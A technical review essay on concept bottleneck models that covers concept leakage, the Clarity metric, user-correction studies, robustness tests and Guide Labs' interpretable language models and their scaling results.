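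The concept embedding model shows the user one probability per concept, but its final layer uses vectors that contain much more information. A classifier given only the displayed probabilities is less accurate than the model by 7 points with class-level labels and 15 with per-photograph labels. The same kind of classifier nearly matches the model's accuracy when given the vectors, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the gap.

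The joint bottleneck has a much smaller gap, which isn't clear evidence of a hidden path. Its final layer was trained together with the rest of the network, while the new classifier was trained on frozen scores. This difference alone could account for a gap of a few points.

In another test, the researchers found the species whose official concept list was closest to the list the concept embedding model displayed for each photograph. That species matched the model's prediction 79.5% of the time. For the remaining fifth or so of the photographs, a user who looked up the displayed concepts in a field guide would identify a different species from the one the model predicted.

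### Where the species information enters

Displayed concept scores can also contain information beyond the named concepts. To find the source of this extra information, Saralajew and colleagues built variants of one model and measured how well a linear classifier could identify species from each variant's frozen concept scores.

The experiments varied how much of the image each feature could depend on. A ResNet-50 can combine evidence from the whole bird, while a BagNet limits each feature to a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. The experiments also compared separate layers for each concept with one shared layer, and concept-only training with joint training. All variants used class-level labels.

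| What each feature sees | Concept layers | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | separate | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole image | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33-pixel patch | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 33-pixel patch | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| 33-pixel patch | separate | joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
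| 17-pixel patch | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting features to 33-pixel patches lowered the recoverable species accuracy from 72% to 43%, more than any other single change with separate layers. So most of the species information had come from evidence spread over a larger area. Some of the drop is a side effect, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing, and concept accuracy fell as well.

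Joint training raised the recoverable accuracy from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is a stronger form of the mechanism in the curlew example, because the task loss moved many scores across the threshold between "present" and "absent".

This can happen without joint training, however. The whole-image model in the top row was trained without a task loss, yet its concept scores still identified 72% of the birds, and 72.6% when rounded to yes or no. With class-level labels, learning the concepts amounts to learning a 112-part code for the species. Leakage scores based on those labels may not reveal this, because the true concept labels also identify the species.

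The audit separately examined one more route. A standard concept score multiplies the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and a measure of how well their directions match. Only the last reflects how well the image matches that concept. In a standard bottleneck, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths barely changed concept accuracy (82.8% to 81.6%) but reduced task accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

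Saralajew and colleagues caution against reading the table as an exact breakdown. They didn't test every combination of settings, and swapping a ResNet for a BagNet changes more than the patch size. The 43% figure is close to the 37.5% that human labels support, but the two figures are based on different kinds of labels. When the same patch-based model learned from per-photograph labels, its scores supported only 25%.

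### Does the score look at the right part of the bird?

Margeloiu and colleagues raised this question in 2021 using saliency maps. Their maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the legs. This happened with both independent and joint training, so the task loss wasn't the cause. They also warned that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

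A patch-based model allows a more direct check, because each score comes from a known patch. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often that patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the correct body part:

| Concept describes | Class-level labels | Per-photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly predicted the labels for bodies, wings and tails from the head. The head is often the best clue to the species, and the species determines all the labels. The model relied on this shortcut less with per-photograph labels, though it still rarely located tails and legs.

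The researchers then blurred the body part that each concept describes and measured the change in the concept's score. In the patch-based model, the average score fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. In the concept embedding model, it fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than with a random area. The models differ in their score scales, backbones and image crops, so the drops can't be compared directly between models, but the effects of targeted and random blurring can be compared within each model.

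For the concept embedding model, the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user would see the prediction change while the concept scores stayed almost the same. This seems to me the clearest evidence in the audit that the displayed concepts can fail to explain the model's predictions, although it comes from one dataset and one architecture.

### Clarity: counting whether the active concepts are true

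Ordinary concept accuracy rewards a model for saying "absent", since most concepts are. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a measure that avoids this. It combines three quantities:

- *Accuracy* is the share of images with the correct label.
- *Sparsity* is the share of concepts that are switched off for an image, averaged over images.
- *Precision* is the share of switched-on concepts that the human labels confirm.

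Clarity is the harmonic mean of accuracy, sparsity and precision, 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/sparsity + 1/precision), so it stays low if any one of them is low. The table shows four bird models that use all 312 attributes. Each has a mask, computed from the image, that switches concepts on or off. The concept scores come either from CLIP, which received no concept labels, or from a predictor trained on per-photograph labels.

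| Concept scores | Method for learning the mask | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ℓ₀ penalty | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | ℓ₀ penalty | 80.0% | 0.843 | 0.339 | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

The most accurate model switches on about 51 concepts per photograph, and only about 15% of them are correct. Picking concepts at random would get about 10% right if roughly 30 of the 312 attributes are present. CLIP's attribute scores were also close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.565. The model's accuracy must therefore come from patterns in the scores and the mask that have little to do with the attributes' names.

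The model with the highest Clarity activates about 11 concepts, gets just over half of them right, and loses 5.7 points of accuracy. Results are similar on scene photographs, where the model with the highest Clarity has a precision of only 0.345 and an accuracy of 56.4%, compared with 65.1% for the most accurate model.

Panousis and Marcos report a Clarity of 0.63 for a standard bottleneck, but their formula gives about 0.71 for the accuracy (61.7%), sparsity (0.936) and precision (0.653) they list. That is close to their best model's score, so the learned mask's advantage may be mainly in accuracy.

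They also asked 50 people to look at the active concepts for 30 images and judge whether the model had classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97), slightly less with precision alone (0.94), and negatively with accuracy (−0.47). The reported p-values imply that these correlations rest on only eight models. The trust scores also measure whether people believed the model, not whether they could tell when it was wrong.

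Measuring clarity requires human labels for every image, and on the bird dataset those labels are noisy, so the measured precision of 0.54 may understate the true value. Clarity can also miss leakage of the kind in the curlew example, because a model that activates only true concepts has perfect precision even if the concepts' exact scores encode the species.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. When the labelled concepts are incomplete, a model needs some extra information to be accurate. Machine-made concept lists don't remove the problem, because models that use them still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks.

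He also objects that critics rarely define "interpretable", which makes the claim that leakage destroys interpretability impossible to test. By the usual measures, his leaky hybrid with 500 extra units looked about as interpretable as a strict bottleneck.

One of his experiments suggests that networks will organise concept information if training encourages it. He took an ordinary network with no concept loss and chose 22 units near its output. During training, he replaced their values with the true values of 22 bird concepts and penalised mistakes in the resulting species prediction. The units' own values came to predict those concepts, with an average AUROC of 80.8%, although training never directly rewarded this.

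This is a good argument against banning extra information, but it covers only some kinds of leakage. He requires the extra information to be separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. In the curlew example, the species code is inside the beak score, so correcting the score erases the code. Verghese and colleagues have also shown that his formal conditions don't guarantee that corrections help.

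Another weakness of the bird experiments as a defence is that they use class-level labels. A model that recognises the species from the head and fills in the concepts from the species would also get good concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga regards such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and sets them aside. That is reasonable for testing whether leakage in particular does harm, but shortcuts are still a problem for a user who wants to know why the model predicted "curved beak".

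The two sides disagree less than it seems. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless when the concepts are incomplete. They ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before attributing it to the concepts.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes only yes-or-no values to the final layer. In Havasi and colleagues' version, the final layer is trained on the true concept labels. To make a prediction, the model samples many lists of yes-or-no values from its concept probabilities and averages the resulting label predictions. Because the final layer is never trained on the network's own scores, it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in them.

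Hard concepts lose some legitimate information as well. Suppose a model can't tell whether an animal has "fur" or "scales" and gives each a probability of 50%. If it draws them independently, a quarter of its lists will contain both and another quarter neither, although almost every animal in the data has exactly one. A final layer that receives the probabilities can learn what this pair of values means. Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts one after another, so the model can learn that the two exclude each other. But it then has to draw the concepts in sequence, and corrections need a modified sampling procedure.

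Other remedies change the loss. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty on task leakage, which lowered the measured leakage from 0.279 to 0.075. Leakage between concepts also fell substantially, although the penalty doesn't target it. The table compares the penalty's effect on accuracy with the effects of other changes. The rows on rounding and patches come from the audit and show how well a new classifier could identify species from the concept scores.

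| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage penalty | 98.18% | 97.97% |
| Rounding a joint bottleneck's scores, class-level labels | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Rounding a joint bottleneck's scores, per-photograph labels | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Rounding a concept embedding model's scores, per-photograph labels | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Independent instead of joint training, birds (Koh and colleagues) | 80.1% | 76.0% |
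| 33-pixel patches instead of the whole image | 72.1% | 42.8% |

The leakage penalty seems to barely reduce accuracy, but a loss would be hard to see on a task where the model is already 98% accurate. With class-level labels, rounding the concept scores to yes or no also barely reduces accuracy, but this is less encouraging because the yes-or-no lists still identify the species. With per-photograph labels, where the exact scores carry more of the information, rounding lowers accuracy by 5 to 13 points. The loss also grows when concepts are missing, as it did for Marcou and colleagues' hard bottleneck.

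*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty that limits how much information the concept layer keeps about the image while preserving its information about the label. Across six kinds of bottleneck and three datasets, the paper reports higher task accuracy, less leakage, and concept predictions that were at least as good. Discarding irrelevant detail could plausibly help a network generalise. But task leakage consists of information about the label, which the objective protects, so there is no obvious reason why the penalty would remove a code like the one for curlews and whimbrels.

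None of these changes to the scores or the loss makes a network use the right part of the image. In the audit, per-photograph labels helped most with this, but they lowered the joint bottleneck's accuracy by about 14 points.

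## What does the concept structure give in return?

Users can correct the concepts that a concept bottleneck model predicts, and the model may depend less on misleading backgrounds than an ordinary network does. Predictions improve greatly when researchers simulate perfect corrections, but real people have gained much less so far. In the largest study, participants who could see and change a model's concepts were right 83% of the time, compared with 79% to 81% for those who saw only its predicted label. These differences were not statistically significant.

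### Corrections from a user who is never wrong

Most experiments simulate the user with an oracle that looks up the true value of each concept. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used validation data to choose a fixed order for correcting the ten concepts. Correcting two of them lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3, roughly a third below the prediction-only baseline. Without corrections, the best bottlenecks were only 5% better than that baseline. When Margeloiu and colleagues predicted severity from all ten true values, the error was 0.16, so two corrections achieve nearly half of the possible improvement.

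For the bird images, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, so a single answer about wing colour set every wing-colour unit. They didn't correct concepts that weren't visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They chose the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

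The bird result also looks better than it should because the oracle supplies class-level labels, so a user who enters all 112 values has in effect identified the species.

Corrections can also help on much larger tasks. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an ImageNet experiment in which researchers raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each image. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edits fixed 41% of the wrong predictions and changed 2.7% of the right ones. The researchers attribute the gain to the match between concept names and units, which they tested by shuffling the labels among the units.

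In one of their examples, the model wrongly predicted "barbershop" because it had detected "a sign that says barbershop", and deleting that concept fixed the prediction. But a user who can tell there is no such sign probably doesn't need the concept to see that the prediction is wrong. Corrections are more useful when the concepts are easier to judge than the label. For example, someone who doesn't know a bird's species can still judge its wing colour.

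To decide whether a bottleneck is worth its cost, the relevant comparison is with an unrestricted network. *Measuring What Matters* defines

gain = accuracy of the bottleneck after corrections − accuracy of the unrestricted network

A bottleneck that starts five points behind the unrestricted network and improves by three after corrections has a gain of −2, so the user would have been better off using the unrestricted network and making no corrections.

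Corrections can also save work. The same paper has a model check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct. If the model misjudges each concept 1% of the time, independently, it rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of valid boards. When a board is doubtful, the model can flag one row and one block for a person to check instead of the whole board. The paper measures the benefit as the share of boards the model handles minus the average share of concepts people check. If a model handles 40% of boards and people check 5% of the concepts, the work saved is 35%.

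### Why protecting task accuracy can ruin corrections

In Koh and colleagues' knee experiments, the independent bottleneck had slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models without corrections, but the lowest error once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts. Its final part learned from true concept values, which are what the oracle supplies. The final parts of the other two models learned from predicted values, so a correction gives them unfamiliar input.

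A small loss weight makes the mismatch worse, which is why true concept values slightly increased the error of the joint knee model with λ = 0.01. Suppose such a network outputs 0.8 for a grade 2 bone spur. The concept loss barely penalises the wrong scale, and the final part can still predict severity correctly by multiplying the value by 2.5. If a radiologist replaces 0.8 with the true value of 2, the final part also multiplies that by 2.5, and the severity prediction is then based on a grade 5 spur.

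Correcting a concept value also erases any information that leaked into the unit, for example about the width of the joint space. The freedom that lets joint training protect task accuracy therefore also lets concept values drift from those a user would enter.

A model can be accurate and still respond well to corrections, as the joint knee model did with λ = 1. On the birds, though, the more accurate version was harder to correct. Its final layer took logits as input instead of probabilities, and a logit has no "true" value for a user to enter. Koh and colleagues therefore set each corrected logit to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept was absent and the 95th if it was present.

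High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee that corrections will work. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer network after the knee concepts with a single linear layer, accuracy before corrections stayed about the same but corrections helped less. They couldn't explain this. Severity may depend on combinations of findings, which a linear layer can't represent, and this may matter more once the concept values are exact.

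Leakage can make a model temporarily less accurate as someone corrects its concepts. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, models with a penalty on excess information became more accurate with every group of corrected concepts, while the accuracy of ordinary joint bottlenecks dipped partway through. The paper attributes the dips to leaky concept values, which fits Verghese and colleagues' finding that correcting only some of the concepts can do harm.

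### Birds on the wrong background

Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts protect against shortcuts, such as recognising gulls by the water behind them. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one randomly chosen kind of background, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species.

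The baseline misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. The bottlenecks had a large advantage, although all the models did far worse than on ordinary photographs. The joint model's concept error also more than doubled, from 3.1% to 6.9%.

Shared concepts make the background less useful as a shortcut. To predict the species from the background, a network has to learn one association per species, such as "forest path means black-billed cuckoo". If 40 of the 200 species have black wings, predicting "black wings" from the background means learning 40 unrelated places, whereas the wings themselves look roughly alike across those species. The background still determines every concept in the training data, so the network could still use it, but recognizing the wings is now simpler.

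This protection would be weaker in at least three situations:

- *The concept belongs to very few species.* Predicting it is then almost the same as predicting the species. Koh and colleagues' concepts each apply to at least ten species.
- *Species that share the concept also share a background.* Most birds with webbed feet live near water, so a network could learn to predict "webbed feet" from water. Koh and colleagues assigned places at random, which removed such links.
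- *The change affects the concepts themselves.* Blur can hide a wing pattern whatever is behind the bird.

Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts won't necessarily make a model more robust. They don't report results for an auxiliary concept branch on these images, so it isn't clear whether the robustness comes from learning the concepts or from having to predict through them.

### Coloured backgrounds, snow and fog

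Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou ran a similar test with coop-CBM, which uses an auxiliary label loss during training but predicts only from concepts. They gave each species a background colour that appeared in 80% of its training images but 30% of the shifted test images. In a second test, the model had to tell men from women in photographs of faces, and the misleading clue was blonde hair, which was linked to women in the training data.

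| Model | Birds, usual colours | Birds, shifted colours | Faces, usual link | Faces, shifted link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only baseline | 86.9% | 27.7% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1% | 30.9% | 93.8% | 76.2% |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6% | 32.9% | 94.7% | 80.1% |
| coop-CBM | 84.9% | 35.4% | 95.4% | 81.3% |
| coop-CBM with orthogonality loss | 85.8% | 36.2% | 95.9% | 82.0% |

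The full coop-CBM scored 1.1 points below the baseline on birds with the usual colours and 8.5 points above it on birds with shifted colours. The joint bottleneck lost more on the usual colours and gained less on the shifted ones. On the faces, the independent bottleneck was no more robust than the baseline. The reported variation on the shifted images is about two to three points, so it is less certain how the concept models rank against each other than that the baseline comes last on the birds.

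Concepts did not offer the same protection against damaged images. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou added seven kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and fog, to the bird photographs. Average accuracy was 63.3% for the baseline, 63.4% for the joint bottleneck and 64.9% for the full coop-CBM. The full coop-CBM's lead of 1.6 points over the baseline is slightly smaller than its lead on clean photographs, so it was more accurate in general but not more resistant to corruption. On the animal photographs, however, its lead grew from 0.8 points on clean images to 2.2 on corrupted ones.

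They also put a shortcut into the concepts by adding a different amount of noise to the concept labels for each group of species. A concept layer can't protect a model from a flaw in the concepts, and accuracy on the birds was lower than with ordinary labels: 71.0% instead of 80.1% for the joint bottleneck, and 72.7% instead of 84.1% for the full coop-CBM.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

A user most needs to correct a model when an image differs from its training data, for example a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* reports that corrections are much less reliable on such images if information can reach the model's prediction without passing through its concepts.

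The researchers added speckled noise to test images and corrected concepts in random order. Once they had corrected every concept, an ordinary bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its final layer received the same values in both cases. The concept embedding model remained much less accurate on noisy images even with every concept corrected, because its vectors still carried information from the corrupted image that the final layer had not been trained to handle.

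The extra information that makes up for incomplete concepts on ordinary images can therefore spoil corrections on unusual ones. The paper's solution, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and an image-specific part:

concept vector = fixed part + (1 − uncertainty) × image-specific part

The uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept probability, which is 1 at a probability of 50% and approaches 0 as the probability nears 0% or 100%. The model keeps about 92% of the image-specific part at a probability of 99%, about half at 90%, and none at 50%. Noisy images tend to make concept predictions less certain, so the model keeps less of the unreliable information.

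On clean images, MixCEM was at most about two points less accurate than the concept embedding model. After corrections on noisy animal images with incomplete concepts, its accuracy was up to about 48% higher. Before any corrections, though, noise still lowered its accuracy substantially. With only a quarter of the bird concepts and noise in 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 74.5% on clean photographs. The concept embedding model's accuracy on the noisy images was 24.1%.

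### What happens when people use the concepts

Oracle experiments show what a model can do with perfect information, but not whether people will supply that information or make better decisions as a result. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested both questions with 705 online participants. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other 342 distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest".

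Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The researchers randomly assigned people to four levels of help. The model used only six concepts, to keep the display manageable.

| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

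All three kinds of help improved accuracy on the emails, with no significant difference among them. On the sparrows, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no help. The label alone was not, but it also didn't differ significantly from either concept version.

Concepts were most useful on the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts judged 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The concepts may have helped people notice that the model's reasons were poor.

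Participants were more likely to change wrongly detected concepts than correct ones. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On the emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are harder to judge, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and making a change brought no benefit.

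About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which is only just significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence that corrections help, because people who choose to interact may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference on the emails. But being careful would have helped less there, because the concepts were harder to check.

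Interaction may also make people more critical of the model. Those who changed concepts rated it lower on whether it could outperform a novice, although overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

The sparrow study favoured concepts because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the concept labels by hand. The predicted labels all came from the same bottleneck, so the study doesn't measure any accuracy lost by using one. A label from a more accurate unrestricted network might have helped people just as much as the concepts did.

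### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

A smaller experiment shows why better concepts may not lead to better decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with the help of a model that was right on 70% of them. Seven doctors changed concept values, 93 times in total.

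The doctors' changes generally made the concepts more accurate or left them about as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis, apparently because the doctors adjusted concepts that the model gave little weight. Doctors who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

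Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards. Seeing the concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The combined improvement was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), but would not have been in a two-tailed one. Changing the concepts brought no significant improvement. Each group had only 13 people.

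The doctors may also have trusted the model too much. When they left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with it 82% of the time, well above its 70% accuracy. When they changed concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues think this suggests that interacting with the concepts helps people judge how far to trust a model. But the doctors may have changed the concepts in cases where they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

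### Corrections by people who make mistakes

Replacing the model's prediction of a yes-or-no concept with a person's answer helps on average only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the model. Untrained workers would not meet this condition on the bird dataset, because their labels disagree with the class-level labels on about 18% of concepts, while the joint bottleneck's predictions disagree on 3.1%.

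Some of those disagreements are accurate observations, such as "no black legs" when the legs are out of view, but they could still mislead a model trained on class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues make a related point about concept scores that depend on the wrong part of the image. If the final layer has learned to treat "curved beak" as general evidence about the species, a correction based on the beak will mean something different from what the layer learned.

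Bogani and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of when people's changes improve the concepts. Let a be the share of concepts that the model gets right. At the rates for the sparrows, people fix more concepts than they spoil if

0.33 × (1 − a) > 0.05 × a

which holds when a is below about 87%. For the emails, the limit is about 71%. These figures probably understate people's ability, because some changes may have been experiments to see how the prediction would respond. They suggest that asking people to review every concept of an already accurate model could make its concepts worse.

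A better approach is to ask for help only where a person is likely to know more than the model. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a bottleneck to hand individual concepts to a person. Their objective favours doing so when

probability that the person is wrong + cost of asking < probability that the model is wrong

If the model has an 8% chance of being wrong, the person has a 5% chance, and asking the person carries a penalty of 0.05, the model should keep its own answer. For one photograph of a sparrow, a model deferred to a person on only five of 112 concepts, and the person's answers corrected its species prediction.

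When the simulated people made realistic mistakes, a model that could hand concepts over to them no longer did better on average than one that couldn't. Pugnana and colleagues generated these people's answers about the bird concepts from the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%.

People can also say how sure they are, but this helps only if models can use that information. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) collected 4,984 answers in which people spread their confidence over the possible values of an attribute, such as several wing colours. Existing concept models performed poorly with these graded answers, though training on uncertain labels helped with some simpler kinds of uncertainty.

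Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou chose which concepts to correct using a score that combines the model's uncertainty about a concept, the concept's weight in the prediction, and the person's confidence. They estimated that confidence from the workers' visibility ratings. In their simulations, corrections helped most when the score included it.

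## Does the cost stay small in large language models?

The drop in accuracy seems to stay small in the one large test on text, but the models in that test can bypass their labelled concepts. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, trained models with and without a layer of concepts. It found a small gap in loss that did not widen with more computing power. However, Guide Labs can compare the two kinds of model over only a tenfold range of compute, and its largest model has no counterpart without concepts.

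Language is a harder case than birds or knees. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and Guide Labs' models have 100,281 possible tokens. The 112 bird attributes can in principle identify every species, but no list of topics determines the next token. A passage about Mediterranean cuisine, written as step-by-step instructions, could continue with "simmer", "the" or a comma. The concept set is therefore always incomplete. The labels also have to cover more than a trillion tokens of training text, far more than people could annotate.

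### Labelling a trillion tokens

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Atlas, the system that produced the concepts and the labels. It works in three stages:

1. *Tagging.* Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically of about 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code). A language model then wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, covering its topic, purpose and tone. This gave 14 million different tags.
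2. *Merging.* A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell into the same one. Atlas discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts.
3. *Labelling.* A smaller network learned to predict these concepts from a chunk of text, then labelled about 11 billion chunks.

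The names are better than the labels. Guide Labs showed people the words most strongly associated with a concept and asked them to rate possible names from 1 to 5. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50, although this test covered only 34 concepts. A language model rated how well the labels from the third stage fitted their chunks. Its ratings averaged 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present" and 2 means "weakly present".

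### From concepts to the next token

The concept module sits between the backbone, here a transformer, and the output layer. At each position in the text, the transformer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. In an ordinary model, the output layer turns h directly into a logit for every possible token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead gives the output layer a sum of three parts:

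h̄ = known part + unknown part + residual

- *Known part.* The module gives each labelled concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector, and the known part is the sum of these vectors weighted by their activations.
- *Unknown part.* This works the same way for 101,196 concepts that have no labels, which correspond to the unsupervised units in image models.
- *Residual.* This is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two parts.

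Because the output layer is linear, each token's logit is also a sum. Each concept contributes its activation multiplied by the dot product of its vector and the token's output weights. In the invented example below, the model chooses between "simmer" and "boil" in a recipe.

| Part | Activation | Match with "simmer" | Adds to "simmer" | Match with "boil" | Adds to "boil" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
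| Cooking methods (known) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Slow cooking (known) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Unlabelled concept | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.3 | – | 0.9 |
| Logit | | | 6.2 | | 4.8 |

The lead of 1.4 makes "simmer" about four times as likely as "boil". If a user switches off "slow cooking", the logits become 4.7 and 5.3, and "boil" becomes almost twice as likely as "simmer". "Cooking methods" contributes the most to both logits, but switching it off would not change the odds between these two words.

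Training combines four losses:

- *Token loss* is the usual loss for predicting text, computed from h̄.
- *Concept-presence loss* compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, without saying where, so the module first computes the probability that it occurs at least once. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three positions, that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78.
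- *Reconstruction loss* trains the unknown part to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled concepts.
- *Independence loss* penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts.

The last two losses update only the part of the module that computes the unknown concepts, so only the concept-presence loss can conflict directly with the token loss in the backbone. The concept-presence loss is very small. Its weight is 1, but the formula averages over all 33,732 concepts, most of which are absent from any given chunk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, it ended at about 0.002, compared with a validation loss of 2.72 for the text. Loss values don't measure gradients, but the small size of this loss may be one reason why the concept labels interfere so little with prediction.

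The formula also penalises activating a concept that has no label. Guide Labs treats a missing label as unknown rather than absent when it trains the Atlas annotator, but the language model's loss doesn't make this distinction.

### The residual

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) describes the design without a residual. It defines h̄ as the sum of the known and unknown parts and states that every prediction must go through concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that released the finished model, adds the residual as a third path.

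The residual equals h minus the other two parts, so the three parts sum to h. In an ordinary prediction, the trained model's output layer therefore receives the same hidden state it would have received without the module. Editing a concept changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value, because a recalculated residual would cancel the edit.

Training discourages the model from relying on this path by applying dropout to the residual, which randomly removes part of it. The dropout rate is 10% in the main training run and 30% in a later stage.

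Guide Labs trained two models with 1.5-billion-parameter backbones, identical except that one had no residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, the model without a residual scored about 31% and the model with one scored about 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model without a residual beat chance by only about half as much. Its validation loss was also clearly higher throughout training. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual.

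The December post reported that models with the concept module nearly matched their baselines at three sizes. If those models had no residual, the two results are hard to reconcile. The post may have omitted the residual, since the later release post mentions one and refers readers back to the December post for the full architecture. The December results are therefore weak evidence that a strict bottleneck reduces performance only slightly.

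Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the other experiment, because the residual gives the token loss a direct path to the backbone during training, which may help the model learn even if the path matters less afterwards. But multiple-choice benchmarks may not show all of the damage to ordinary text prediction.

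### Is the cost a fixed offset?

The main experiment compares two families of autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right, and two families of diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. One family of each type has the concept module. The backbones range from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters.

For each family, Guide Labs set four budgets of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and trained several model sizes at each budget. It fitted a curve to find the lowest achievable loss at each budget, then fitted a power law through the four results:

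lowest loss = a × computeᵅ

The concept models' budgets include the module's computation. The table gives the exponent α with its 90% interval. The last column gives the loss that a second, more flexible formula predicts for unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | Compute budgets (FLOPs) | Exponent α | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 |
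| Autoregressive with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 |

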